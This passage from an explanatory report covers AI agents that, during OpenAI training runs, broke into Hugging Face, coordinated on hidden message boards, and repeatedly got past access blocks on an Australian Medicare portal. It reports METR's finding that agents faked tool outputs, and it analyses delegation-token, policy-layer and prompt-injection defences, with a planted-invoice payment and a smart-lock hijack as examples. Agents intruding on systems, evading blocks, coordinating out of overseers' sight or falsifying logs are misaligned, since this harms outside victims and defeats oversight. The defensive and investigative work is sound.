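| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in its own systems leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

Four days after its agents had stopped attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI still thought it might be one of the victims. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had built a message board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it. The people who could stop the tests lacked the information they needed. A lack of central authority cannot explain this failure,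 because all the agents belonged to one company.

Faster detection is possible. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

### A single agent at the Medicare portal

The intrusion at Services Australia involved one agent and no message board. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. On 18 June, the agent ran into access restrictions on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It got past repeated blocks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, and entered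 non-public areas.

There it ran commands, read internal files, credentials and statistics, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached medical records or individual patients' data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's broader claim that the agent accessed no sensitive data. That claim is hard to accept if the agent read credentials, since credentials may give access to other systems.

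OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing earlier training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, in an email to a publicly available address.

If OpenAI found out on 1 August, the access had gone unnoticed for 44 days and OpenAI then waited another 40. If it found out on 31 August, the access had gone unnoticed for 74 days and OpenAI then waited another 10. Either way, poor detection accounts for more than half of the delay.

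Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected parties, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

Asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now notifies affected organisations even if it does not fully understand what happened. OpenAI also monitors models in real time during training and told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

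Even a developer that acts quickly has to work out where to report. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* accepts reports of possible weaknesses but directs anyone reporting a cyber-attack to a form on the Australian Signals Directorate's website. A company whose agent has exposed a weakness by exploiting it arguably has something to report through both.

The Medicare case was one of many. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and by October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. In early September,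 OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

### What the affected organisations could see

Hugging Face could see much of what the agents did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring used language models to pick out important security signals, and connections between these signals revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. A later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It combined Hugging Face's logs with logs from a code sandbox that the agents had used.

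Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model that it could run on its own computers.

These records still did not show which model the agents used, who operated them or what task they had. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

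OpenAI had the missing information, including the agents' tasks, their messages and much of their written reasoning, but it needed Hugging Face's evidence to make the connection. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, because an unknown attacker might have broken into OpenAI first and used its server.

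Services Australia was in a much weaker position, as the comparison shows.

| | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the attack | About 700 | One |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, in August |
| What the victim knew before OpenAI contacted it | The agents' actions and the credentials they used, but not their operator | No public sign that it knew of the breach |
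| Time from OpenAI's discovery to notification | Same day | 10 to 40 days |

When only the developer has evidence, a victim cannot easily check whether the developer's account is complete. Outside investigators can help, but OpenAI limited METR's investigation. OpenAI chose the period for METR to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR says no redaction was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

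The developer's records also need protection from the agents themselves. METR found false tool outputs in about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated, because agents had been practising how to run one command while appearing to run another. All the cases it saw were small. OpenAI states that none of the such attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records.

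Even unaltered records are harder to use when agents share a credential, as they did for the package store. METR asks AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers conduct or review investigations of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Test conditions and ordinary use

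Both intrusions occurred during OpenAI's training and evaluation work, not in a product customers were using. For ExploitGym, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests so that it could measure the most its models could do. The agents also lacked the usual system prompts, which contain instructions for deployed models to stay within bounds, and the automatic review of risky tool calls. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.

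The share of agents that joined the attack therefore can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents would do the same. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with its production software and system prompt, and found that models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. It also reports that automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested.

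These results are preliminary and come from the company whose safeguards are in question. The outside investigators did not check them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the subjects outside its scope. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some risk. As a crude estimate, it would reduce 700 agents to seven, and it took only one agent to enter the Medicare portal.

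Whether the agents were part of a test matters much less to the victims. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials either way. Organisations that test powerful agents with fewer safeguards need stronger barriers around those agents, because outsiders suffer some of the damage when the barriers fail.

### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents caused by an AI agent. Raunak and Cihon (2026) had noted in May, in *AI Incident Management*, that the US government's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident-response practice.

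Under the new definition set out in National Law Review, a "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but must define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

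Both OpenAI cases appear to meet the definition. The word "implicit" matters in the Medicare case because the agent got past Services Australia's restrictions, and OpenAI may never have written a rule about that portal. The agent that received the message "GO" is harder to classify, since the instruction came from neither the operator nor an obvious adversary. But the definition covers "one or more" agents, so an investigator can treat the group's actions as uninstructed without classifying each agent separately.

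An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The definition therefore excludes harm caused mainly by prompt injection or by a deliberately backdoored model. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow would not be a control incident, because the attacker directed the agents through a planted support ticket.

This exclusion is sensible because the developer may need to change an agent's training if it departs from its task without outside influence, whereas a hijacked agent needs better protection against hostile text. But people have to know the cause before they can classify the incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not have said whether it was dealing with a control incident or a criminal who had directed the agents.

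The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several address mistakes that OpenAI had made before they existed.

| Suggested practice | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Shut down affected agents and pause similar ones | On 27 June, staff saw the message board and let the evaluation continue |
| Before resuming, verify that the new controls would have caught the incident | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day |
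| Notify every party whose systems the agents compromised, even if it was not the final target | OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection but waited at least ten days to tell Services Australia |
| Share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders | OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem |

Developers should also keep tamper-resistant logs that include tool calls the system refused, and preserve the model's weights if an investigation needs them. They should first make any legally required reports, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near-misses.

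National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Ignoring them currently breaks no rule. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

### Developers, victims and the identity layer

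The most detailed criticism comes from the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of these outside parties was doing either at the time.

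This is partly unfair, because the duty to notify and share evidence exists for the victims' benefit, and the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents. But victims get little guidance on what to do before they are notified, and by then they may have lost their evidence. The Mitiga executive says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If a developer notified such an organisation after 84 days, it would have six days to save the relevant logs. He also says Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, which is longer than the typical retention period.

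His other main objection is that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but do not name the identity layer, which is the accounts, OAuth grants and API tokens through which an agent acts. The systems that receive an agent's requests keep their own records of these, and the agent usually cannot alter those records. The practices ask developers to revoke credentials, but only those "under the organization's control". In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could revoke its own package-store credential, but Hugging Face had to cancel its users' tokens.

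He recommends that companies give each agent its own short-lived credential, record who owns the agent and watch for departures from its normal behaviour. This would help companies that run the agents themselves, such as ServiceNow customers. It would have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia much less, because neither had issued the agents an identity. The agents at Hugging Face used real people's tokens, which an inventory of approved agents would not have flagged.

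Some of his other advice suits these victims better, such as keeping access logs for longer and giving AI developers a clear contact for urgent notices. Hugging Face could also search public datasets for its users' tokens and cancel any it found.

In response to its own criticism, the article notes that NIST plans to address agentic systems in later phases. NIST is also working separately on agent identity. A standard identity could help websites recognise agents that present it honestly, but websites would still have to detect agents using someone else's token.

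## Credentials that narrow at each handoff

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could use other people's bearer tokens. Several researchers and companies propose a safer credential for agents. It would work only for the agent that received it, and an agent that delegated part of its task could pass on only equal or narrower authority.

Attenuation, the rule about narrowing, has a simple form. Let *S*₀ be the set of actions that a person allows for a task, and let *S*ᵢ be the set that the *i*-th agent in the chain may carry out. Then

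*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ … ⊇ *S*ₙ.

An action outside *S*₀ is therefore outside every later set, no matter how long the chain is. This holds even if every model in the chain is hijacked, as long as software outside the models creates and checks the credentials.

### An invoice that asks for a payment

Suppose a manager asks an assistant which of the company's invoices are overdue. She wants it only to read invoices. The assistant passes the question to a finance agent, which opens the invoices. An attacker has sent in an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay $9,400 to a new account, and the finance agent's model follows it.

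| Step | With a shared bearer token | With narrowing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks her question | The assistant uses the token it always uses, which covers {read invoices, read supplier list, send email, make payments} | The assistant gets a token for this task, which covers {read invoices, read supplier list} |
| The assistant calls the finance agent | It passes on the same token | The finance agent gets a token that covers {read invoices}, expires in ten minutes and works for no other agent |
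| The finance agent asks the payment tool for $9,400 | The token is genuine and covers payments | The token does not cover payments |
| Result | The tool sends the money | The tool refuses |

With the shared token, the manager's limit existed only in the wording of her request, which the payment tool didn't have access to. When tokens narrow at each handoff, the finance agent can't get around the refusal by asking the assistant to pay, because the assistant's token for this task doesn't cover payments either.

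The planted text could still lead the finance agent to report the attacker's invoice as overdue, and the manager might then pay it herself.

### How a token can shrink

OAuth already has a procedure for replacing one token with another, called Token Exchange. The assistant sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one for the finance agent. The new token can name the manager as the person concerned, the finance agent as the current actor and the assistant as the previous one. IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), a proposed extension, explains that the field for actors can be nested, so it can record several handoffs. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, is the body that maintains OAuth.)

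Recording the delegation chain does not reduce the authority passed along it. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that Token Exchange does not define how scope should narrow at each handoff, so an authorisation server follows the standard whether it issues a narrower token or an equally broad one.

Macaroons, a token design from 2014, build the narrowing into the token itself. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a code that nobody can work backwards from. Suppose the document server has a secret key *K*. It creates a token, the assistant adds two limits, and the codes are

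*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token number)

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "invoices only")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "expires at 10:15")

The finance agent receives the token number, the two limits and *t*₂. When the agent requests an invoice, the server repeats the calculation from *K* and checks that the result matches *t*₂. The agent can add a third limit by calculating *t*₃ from *t*₂, but it cannot remove the time limit, because that would require *t*₁, which nobody can calculate from *t*₂. Agents can narrow a token without contacting the server.

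The drawback of macaroons is that every tool that checks one must know *K*, as *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) notes. Anyone who has *K* can also create a new token that has no limits, so a company would be unwise to share *K* with another company's tools.

Biscuit tokens avoid this problem with public-key signatures. A tool can check a token with a public key, but can't use that key to create one. Biscuit expresses a token's limits as small rules in a logic language called Datalog, so each tool needs software that can evaluate them. Asor also objects that Biscuit's format does not come from the IETF.

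Narrowing a token's permissions limits what a thief can do with it, and binding the token to a key can make it useless to a thief who lacks that key. With one OAuth extension, DPoP, the authorisation server records the agent's public key in the token, and the agent signs a short proof for each request with its private key. If the tokens in the Hugging Face attack had worked this way, the agents that used them would also have needed the token owners' private keys. With mutual TLS, the agent instead proves its identity when it opens the connection. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, warn that proxies and gateways often end one connection and open another, so the proof doesn't reach the tool.

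### Expiry and cancellation

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen or forgotten token can be used. Kasselman and colleagues want every agent credential to expire, with automatic renewal for agents that need more time. They call static API keys an "antipattern", partly because they are usually long-lived. They also forbid exposing any credential to the language model, so that planted text cannot cause it to reveal one.

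Kasselman and colleagues regard short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give cancellation more weight because agents often queue work. If the manager cancels her request, a sub-agent may still start its part a few minutes later with a valid token. In their design, cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, and before each action the software checks the grant in use and all the grants it came from.

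Immediate revocation conflicts with letting tools check tokens on their own. If the finance agent's token lasts ten minutes and the manager cancels the task after one, a tool that checks tokens on its own will accept it for another nine. DelegateGuard avoids this delay because a single program tracks every grant, but every tool then depends on that program. A reasonable compromise is to let tools check tokens on their own for reading and to require a live check for payments, deletions and anything else that is hard to undo.

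### Work on a common standard

In June 2026 the IETF approved a new charter for the group that maintains OAuth. The charter, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), lists "Complex Delegation" among the group's tasks, including cases where agents act across several organisations. By September 2026 the IETF had not finished a standard for delegation to agents.

At the group's meeting on 1 June, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts about agents and delegation from the previous six months, including seven on how delegation should work. He had used Claude to find and sort them because there were too many for one person to read. According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), another participant complained that people were proposing solutions before they had agreed on the problem. Dick Hardt doubted that OAuth was the right foundation and pointed to a newer protocol, AAuth, which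 had three deployments. Pieter Kasselman distinguished practical additions to existing OAuth systems from replacing the infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, has advanced furthest. By 9 September, WIMSE, an IETF group on software identity, had adopted it and replaced it with its own document. Adoption means the group will work on the text, not that it has approved it. The draft explains how to combine existing protocols and introduces no new ones. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article about the draft's origins, argues that the industry has "an assembly gap" and no shortage of standards.

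Reece (2026) disagrees in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, and argues that existing tokens were designed for one organisation and a few handoffs, so they cannot properly limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly across company boundaries. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company that owns all its agents and tools can assemble the existing parts today, but two companies need a common way to write the limits. Otherwise, one company's payment tool will not be able to interpret the token that the other company's agent presents.

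Several individual drafts try to supply this common form. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it.

- Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, describes a token that lists the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them. An agent can create a narrower token without contacting a server, within limits on the lifetime and the number of handoffs.
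- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, propose that each agent sign the next agent's token with its own key. The tool then checks the whole series of tokens.
- Asor's *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (2026) sets out how a tool can confirm, without contacting a server, that no token in a chain carries more authority than the one before it. Asor intends this approach to converge with Niyikiza's.
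- Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, combines existing mechanisms so that agents never see the underlying OAuth tokens and a cancellation reaches the whole chain immediately.

When Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth mailing list, a reader named Neil replied that creating a narrower token leaves the broader one valid. As far as he could tell, only the last token in the chain was tied to a holder's key. If the finance agent also received the earlier tokens, it might present one of those instead of its own. Tying every token to a key, as Li and colleagues propose, should prevent this.

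### A broker that confines a hijacked agent

Three prototypes give some idea of what narrowing achieves. Their own developers ran all the tests.

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose employer sells agent security, combined the techniques in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It works as follows:

1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker with a key.
2. The broker creates the initial token from the login of the person who made the request.
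3. At each handoff, the broker issues a new token that is short-lived, limited to the sub-task and tied to the receiving agent. Only the agent that holds a token can ask for a narrower version.
4. The broker checks every tool call against the agent's token and records the chain of delegation.
5. When someone revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

To measure the benefit, Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

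The size of this difference means little, because 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks and 8,100 is the size of the environment the researchers built. They acknowledge this and emphasise the more useful result that every tool a company adds increases what a hijacked agent can do under a shared token, whereas under the broker what the agent can do depends only on its task.

The broker also withstood 11 attacks in testing, such as deleting a limit from a token or using a token whose parent had been revoked. It rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any sound signature scheme should. As expected, a further test showed that an attacker who could impersonate an agent could use its stolen token, so tying a token to an agent is only as secure as the agent's key.

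Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible next to a language model's response time. A real broker would add network delays. The tests did not involve a language model, and other researchers cannot repeat them because the code is not public.

### Permitted actions that add up to theft

Narrowing an agent's permissions does not control how the agent combines them. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga, an independent researcher, designed the Agentic Principal Chain (APC) to cover this case too.

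In APC, a scope has four parts: the resources *R* that an agent may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations of actions *X* that it must not carry out in one session. When an agent with scope 1 hands work to an agent whose role allows scope 2, software calculates the new scope as

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

Each handoff can only remove permissions from a credential or add prohibitions to it. If the set of prohibitions *X* pairs reading confidential data with sending data outside the company, an agent that has done one cannot do the other for the rest of the session.

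Before each action, APC checks six things: who is acting, whether the action is within the scope and budget, whether the request belongs to this session, whether a high-impact action has the necessary approval, whether the log is working, and whether the action fits the task the user declared at the start.

Muruaga tested APC on three public collections of attacks: InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Muruaga assumed that the model was already hijacked. In AgentDojo, for instance, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one.

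| Collection | Type of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm through a single action (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money to the attacker | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation, such as creating calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
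| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy attacks, such as exporting data (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% |

The 60.4% is the most informative figure about narrowing. These attacks used a single action the agent was permitted to take, so neither limiting the agent's scope nor forbidding combinations of actions could stop them. If the manager had asked the assistant to pay overdue invoices, the $9,400 payment could have been such an attack. Muruaga acknowledges that stopping one requires checking the action's details, such as the account number, which APC does not do.

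The zeros are weaker evidence for narrowing than they seem, because APC blocked most of these attacks with forbidden combinations and the check against the declared task. Muruaga tested narrowing itself in 99 scenarios written for the test, each with two to eight handoffs, and all of them ended as intended. In a comparison on AgentDojo, a system called Progent, which controls a single agent's tool calls and does not narrow authority between agents, also reduced successful attacks to zero and completed slightly more of the legitimate work than APC.

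The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The list depends on correct labels for the tools, too. In Agent Security Bench, the stealthy attacks that succeeded used two kinds of data-export tool that the test had labeled as writing data instead of sending it outside.

These protections made the agents less useful. Muruaga measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task in 949 pairings of a task and an attack. Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave that approval. The stricter version reduced completion most in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%, and by only 4 points in travel booking.

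Such rules are hard to write. In banking, a ban on paying after reading an outside document would have stopped the invoice attack, but it would also stop an agent from reading a bill and paying it at the user's request. APC lets the declared task lift a ban on a pair of actions, but only before the session starts and without input from the model. Muruaga has published the code and data, so others can check the results.

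### A permitted channel that leaks

Tran-Truong and colleagues, of Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology, built DelegateGuard to control where agents send data. Each grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the labels of data the holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further handoffs are allowed. An agent can delegate only within these limits, and each handoff reduces how many handoffs remain.

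The DelegateGuard monitor was tested on five office workflows, including summarising a contract and reviewing code, with planted instructions in 45 cases. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of those cases respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals. Stronger models might obey the planted instructions less often, but the monitor's decision does not depend on which model made the proposal.

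In a longer test, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B could exchange messages and retry after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. With DelegateGuard, the agents also completed all 45 of the runs that were not attacked.

All nine leaks came from the code review workflow. The agent had to post review comments that outsiders could read, so a hijacked agent could put the secret in a comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of this kind can prevent such a leak. The monitor decides whether to allow a request based on its holder, purpose, operation, labels, destination and ancestry, and never checks its content. A harmless comment and one that contains the secret can be identical in all these respects, so a monitor that allows the first must also allow the second.

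They also compared DelegateGuard with simpler protections, using scripted agents in place of models.

| Protection | Attacked workflows that leaked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that searches outgoing text for the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

A fixed list leaked no more often than DelegateGuard and is much easier to set up. But DelegateGuard blocked ten actions that the list allowed. In five tests, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. A company with one agent and a few tools may reasonably start with a list. Credentials that narrow at each handoff become more valuable when agents start other agents and tasks overlap.

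The text filter stopped every leak but also blocked most of the legitimate work, because a contract summary has to include confidential text for the user who asked for it. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend checking content sent to destinations that outsiders can see. This should block less legitimate work than filtering every message, although agents can paraphrase a secret, as they did in Ma and colleagues' budget test.

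### Deciding what a task needs

The subset rule guarantees only that later agents get no more than *S*₀. Someone still has to choose *S*₀, and the draft by Kasselman and colleagues doesn't cover how to turn a task into a list of permissions. DelegateGuard uses a trusted component to do this, with templates for known workflows, and its guarantee depends on that component being right. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the initial grants, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded even though the monitor enforced the grants correctly.

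Grants that are too narrow are easier to notice than grants that are too broad. Leaving out the permission to send data blocked all 45 legitimate tasks, which a company would notice on the first day. A grant that is too broad causes no error, so companies have more reason to widen grants over time than to narrow them. They could counter this by recording which permissions each type of task uses and removing the rest.

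A model could propose the scope for unusual requests. If the assistant drafts the list of permissions before it opens any invoice, a planted line in an invoice cannot influence the list. The manager could then confirm a short list, such as "read invoices, until noon". If the assistant may ask for more permissions after reading the invoices, the attacker has another chance to influence the request, and the manager needs to see why it has changed.

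For payments, the scope has to cover the amount and recipient as well as the action. A token of the kind Niyikiza describes could permit a payment of at most $2,000 to one account number. The company should take that number from its supplier records, because a limit copied from the attacker's invoice would authorise the payment it was meant to prevent. Such detailed limits take more work to define, and a mistake can block legitimate payments, much as the narrowing policy in Xu and colleagues' tests blocked necessary actions.

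The subset rule also has a gap when one agent delegates to several others at once. If the manager lets the assistant spend $1,000, and the assistant gives each of five sub-agents a token for up to $1,000, every token obeys the rule, but together they permit $5,000. The payment tool still has to check the total, as in the repaired compensation workflow. APC passes the amount already spent down the chain, but Muruaga's proof covers only a single chain, not several agents spending at the same time. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the two main problems that existing systems leave unsolved.

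### Tools that do not check

A narrow token protects a payment system only if the system checks it. If the payment tool accepts any request from inside the company's network, the finance agent can pay the attacker regardless of what its token permits. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore say every tool call, message, memory write and delegation must pass through the monitor, and that a company should also stop agents from opening direct connections to other computers.

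Older systems are an obstacle because many accept only a password or an API key. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to exchange its own credential for one that such a system understands. But the new credential may be much broader than the agent's own, and the older system can't enforce limits it doesn't recognise. It is safer for a gateway to keep the API key, check the agent's narrow token and make the request itself, so the agent never has the key.

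The agent must also be unable to reach any broader credential. A narrow token would not limit an OpenClaw agent if its owner's full password were in a file on the same machine. The same applies to sub-agents that share a program and a connection with the assistant. To set different limits for them, a company has to run them separately or check each one's calls in software that the models cannot change.

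A tool that receives a request from another company may not be able to interpret every limit in the token, and if it can't, it must reject the request. A payment tool that ignored an unfamiliar limit such as "only to this account" would turn a narrow token into a broad one. Because every unfamiliar limit stops the work, tokens that narrow at each handoff are unreliable between companies until the companies agree on a common format. Within one company, the same people can write the limits and configure the tools that check them.

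## One policy layer for many agents

A narrow token protects a company only where a tool checks it, and a company with fifty tools may not want a different team to write the check for each one. Several researchers and vendors therefore propose a common policy layer. This software intercepts every agent's requests and allows or refuses each one according to rules the company keeps in one place.

Microsoft (2026) announced a toolkit of this kind in April. It later added a specification for agent policies and explained why the usual places for rules fall short. Nothing enforces an instruction in a prompt. A check in an application's code can be reliable, but security staff have trouble finding it, and developers must rewrite it when they change frameworks. A classifier that looks for suspicious text has no information about which tool the agent is about to call. General policy engines, which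 compare a request with written rules, give dependable answers, but they don't define when an agent's software should query them or what information it should supply.

### One call through the layer

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a policy layer in enough detail to follow a single call. Suppose the office assistant's email agent wants to send a message:

1. The agent proposes a call to the email tool, with a recipient, a subject and text.
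2. The layer rewrites the proposal in a standard form and calculates a digital fingerprint of it. If the agent lists the same fields in a different order, the fingerprint stays the same.
3. The layer compares the standard form with the current policy and relevant facts, such as the remaining budget. It answers "permit", "deny" or "defer", which means that a person must decide.
4. The layer logs the decision, the time, the policy version, and fingerprints of the action, the facts and the previous log entry. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks its link to the next one.
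5. If the answer is "permit", or a person approves the action, the layer signs a permit for exactly this action.
6. The email tool checks the permit and sends the message. It rejects any request without a matching permit.

The log lets an investigator test whether a new rule would have stopped an old action, without running the agent again.

The standard form prevents an agent from getting around a rule about "production" systems by writing "prod", but it must also preserve differences that matter. Fatmi's layer carries out only one request per fingerprint, so that a repeated request does not send a payment twice. If a company pays the same rent every month, the standard form must include the month or an invoice number, or the layer could treat the second payment as a duplicate.

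### A permission, a prohibition and an obligation

A small policy for the finance agent from the previous section could look like this:

```
Refuse every action that no rule permits.

PERMIT  the finance agent to pay an invoice
        if the amount is at most $2,000

FORBID  any agent to pay an invoice
        if the account number is not in the supplier records

OBLIGE  the finance agent to notify the treasury department
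        within one hour of each payment
```

The prohibition overrides the permission, so the policy gives these answers:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,200 to a recorded account | Permit, and start the one-hour deadline | The permission applies |
| Pay $1,200 to the new account on an attacker's invoice | Refuse | The prohibition applies |
| Pay $5,000 to a recorded account | Refuse | No rule permits it |

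Joshi and colleagues argue that Rego and Cedar, two common policy languages, handle permissions and prohibitions well but have no direct way to express an obligation, such as sending a notice. A policy writer has to add a separate rule that checks afterwards whether the agent sent it. Their own system uses deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty, and attaches the obligation to the permission. It also has "dispensations", which waive an obligation in certain circumstances. In one example, an agent must tell a US financial crime agency about a large payment unless the other party is legally exempt.

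Rules in the language can also cover whole categories. A ban on reading protected health information applies to genetic test results as soon as someone lists them as a type of such information, and nobody has to edit the ban itself.

Joshi and colleagues' prototype enforces permissions and prohibitions more strictly than obligations. It uses the text of a tool's result to tell the agent about an obligation, and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. A hijacked agent therefore can't make a forbidden payment, but it can make a permitted one without reporting it. It would be safer for the payment software to send the report itself.

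Their payments example also shows how hard it is to write a complete policy. The policy is meant to restrict high-value payments, but on its own it would also block small ones, because it permits only payments with treasury approval and the system denies anything that no rule permits.

### A search agent that opens the front door

The finance policy checks one action at a time, regardless of where the request came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the origin matters.

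In one demonstration, a household uses a system in which agents broadcast messages to each other, and one agent controls a smart lock. The user installs a web browsing app from an outside developer. The app's search agent has a hidden instruction to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. The next time the user searches, the search agent broadcasts the unlock request and the smart lock agent opens the door. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it uses the smart lock agent as a confused deputy. An attacker can get the same result with a benign search agent by planting the instruction in web content.

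The researchers' defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, which applies system-wide rules regardless of what an individual program or owner would allow. In many other systems, the owner of a file or device decides who may use it.

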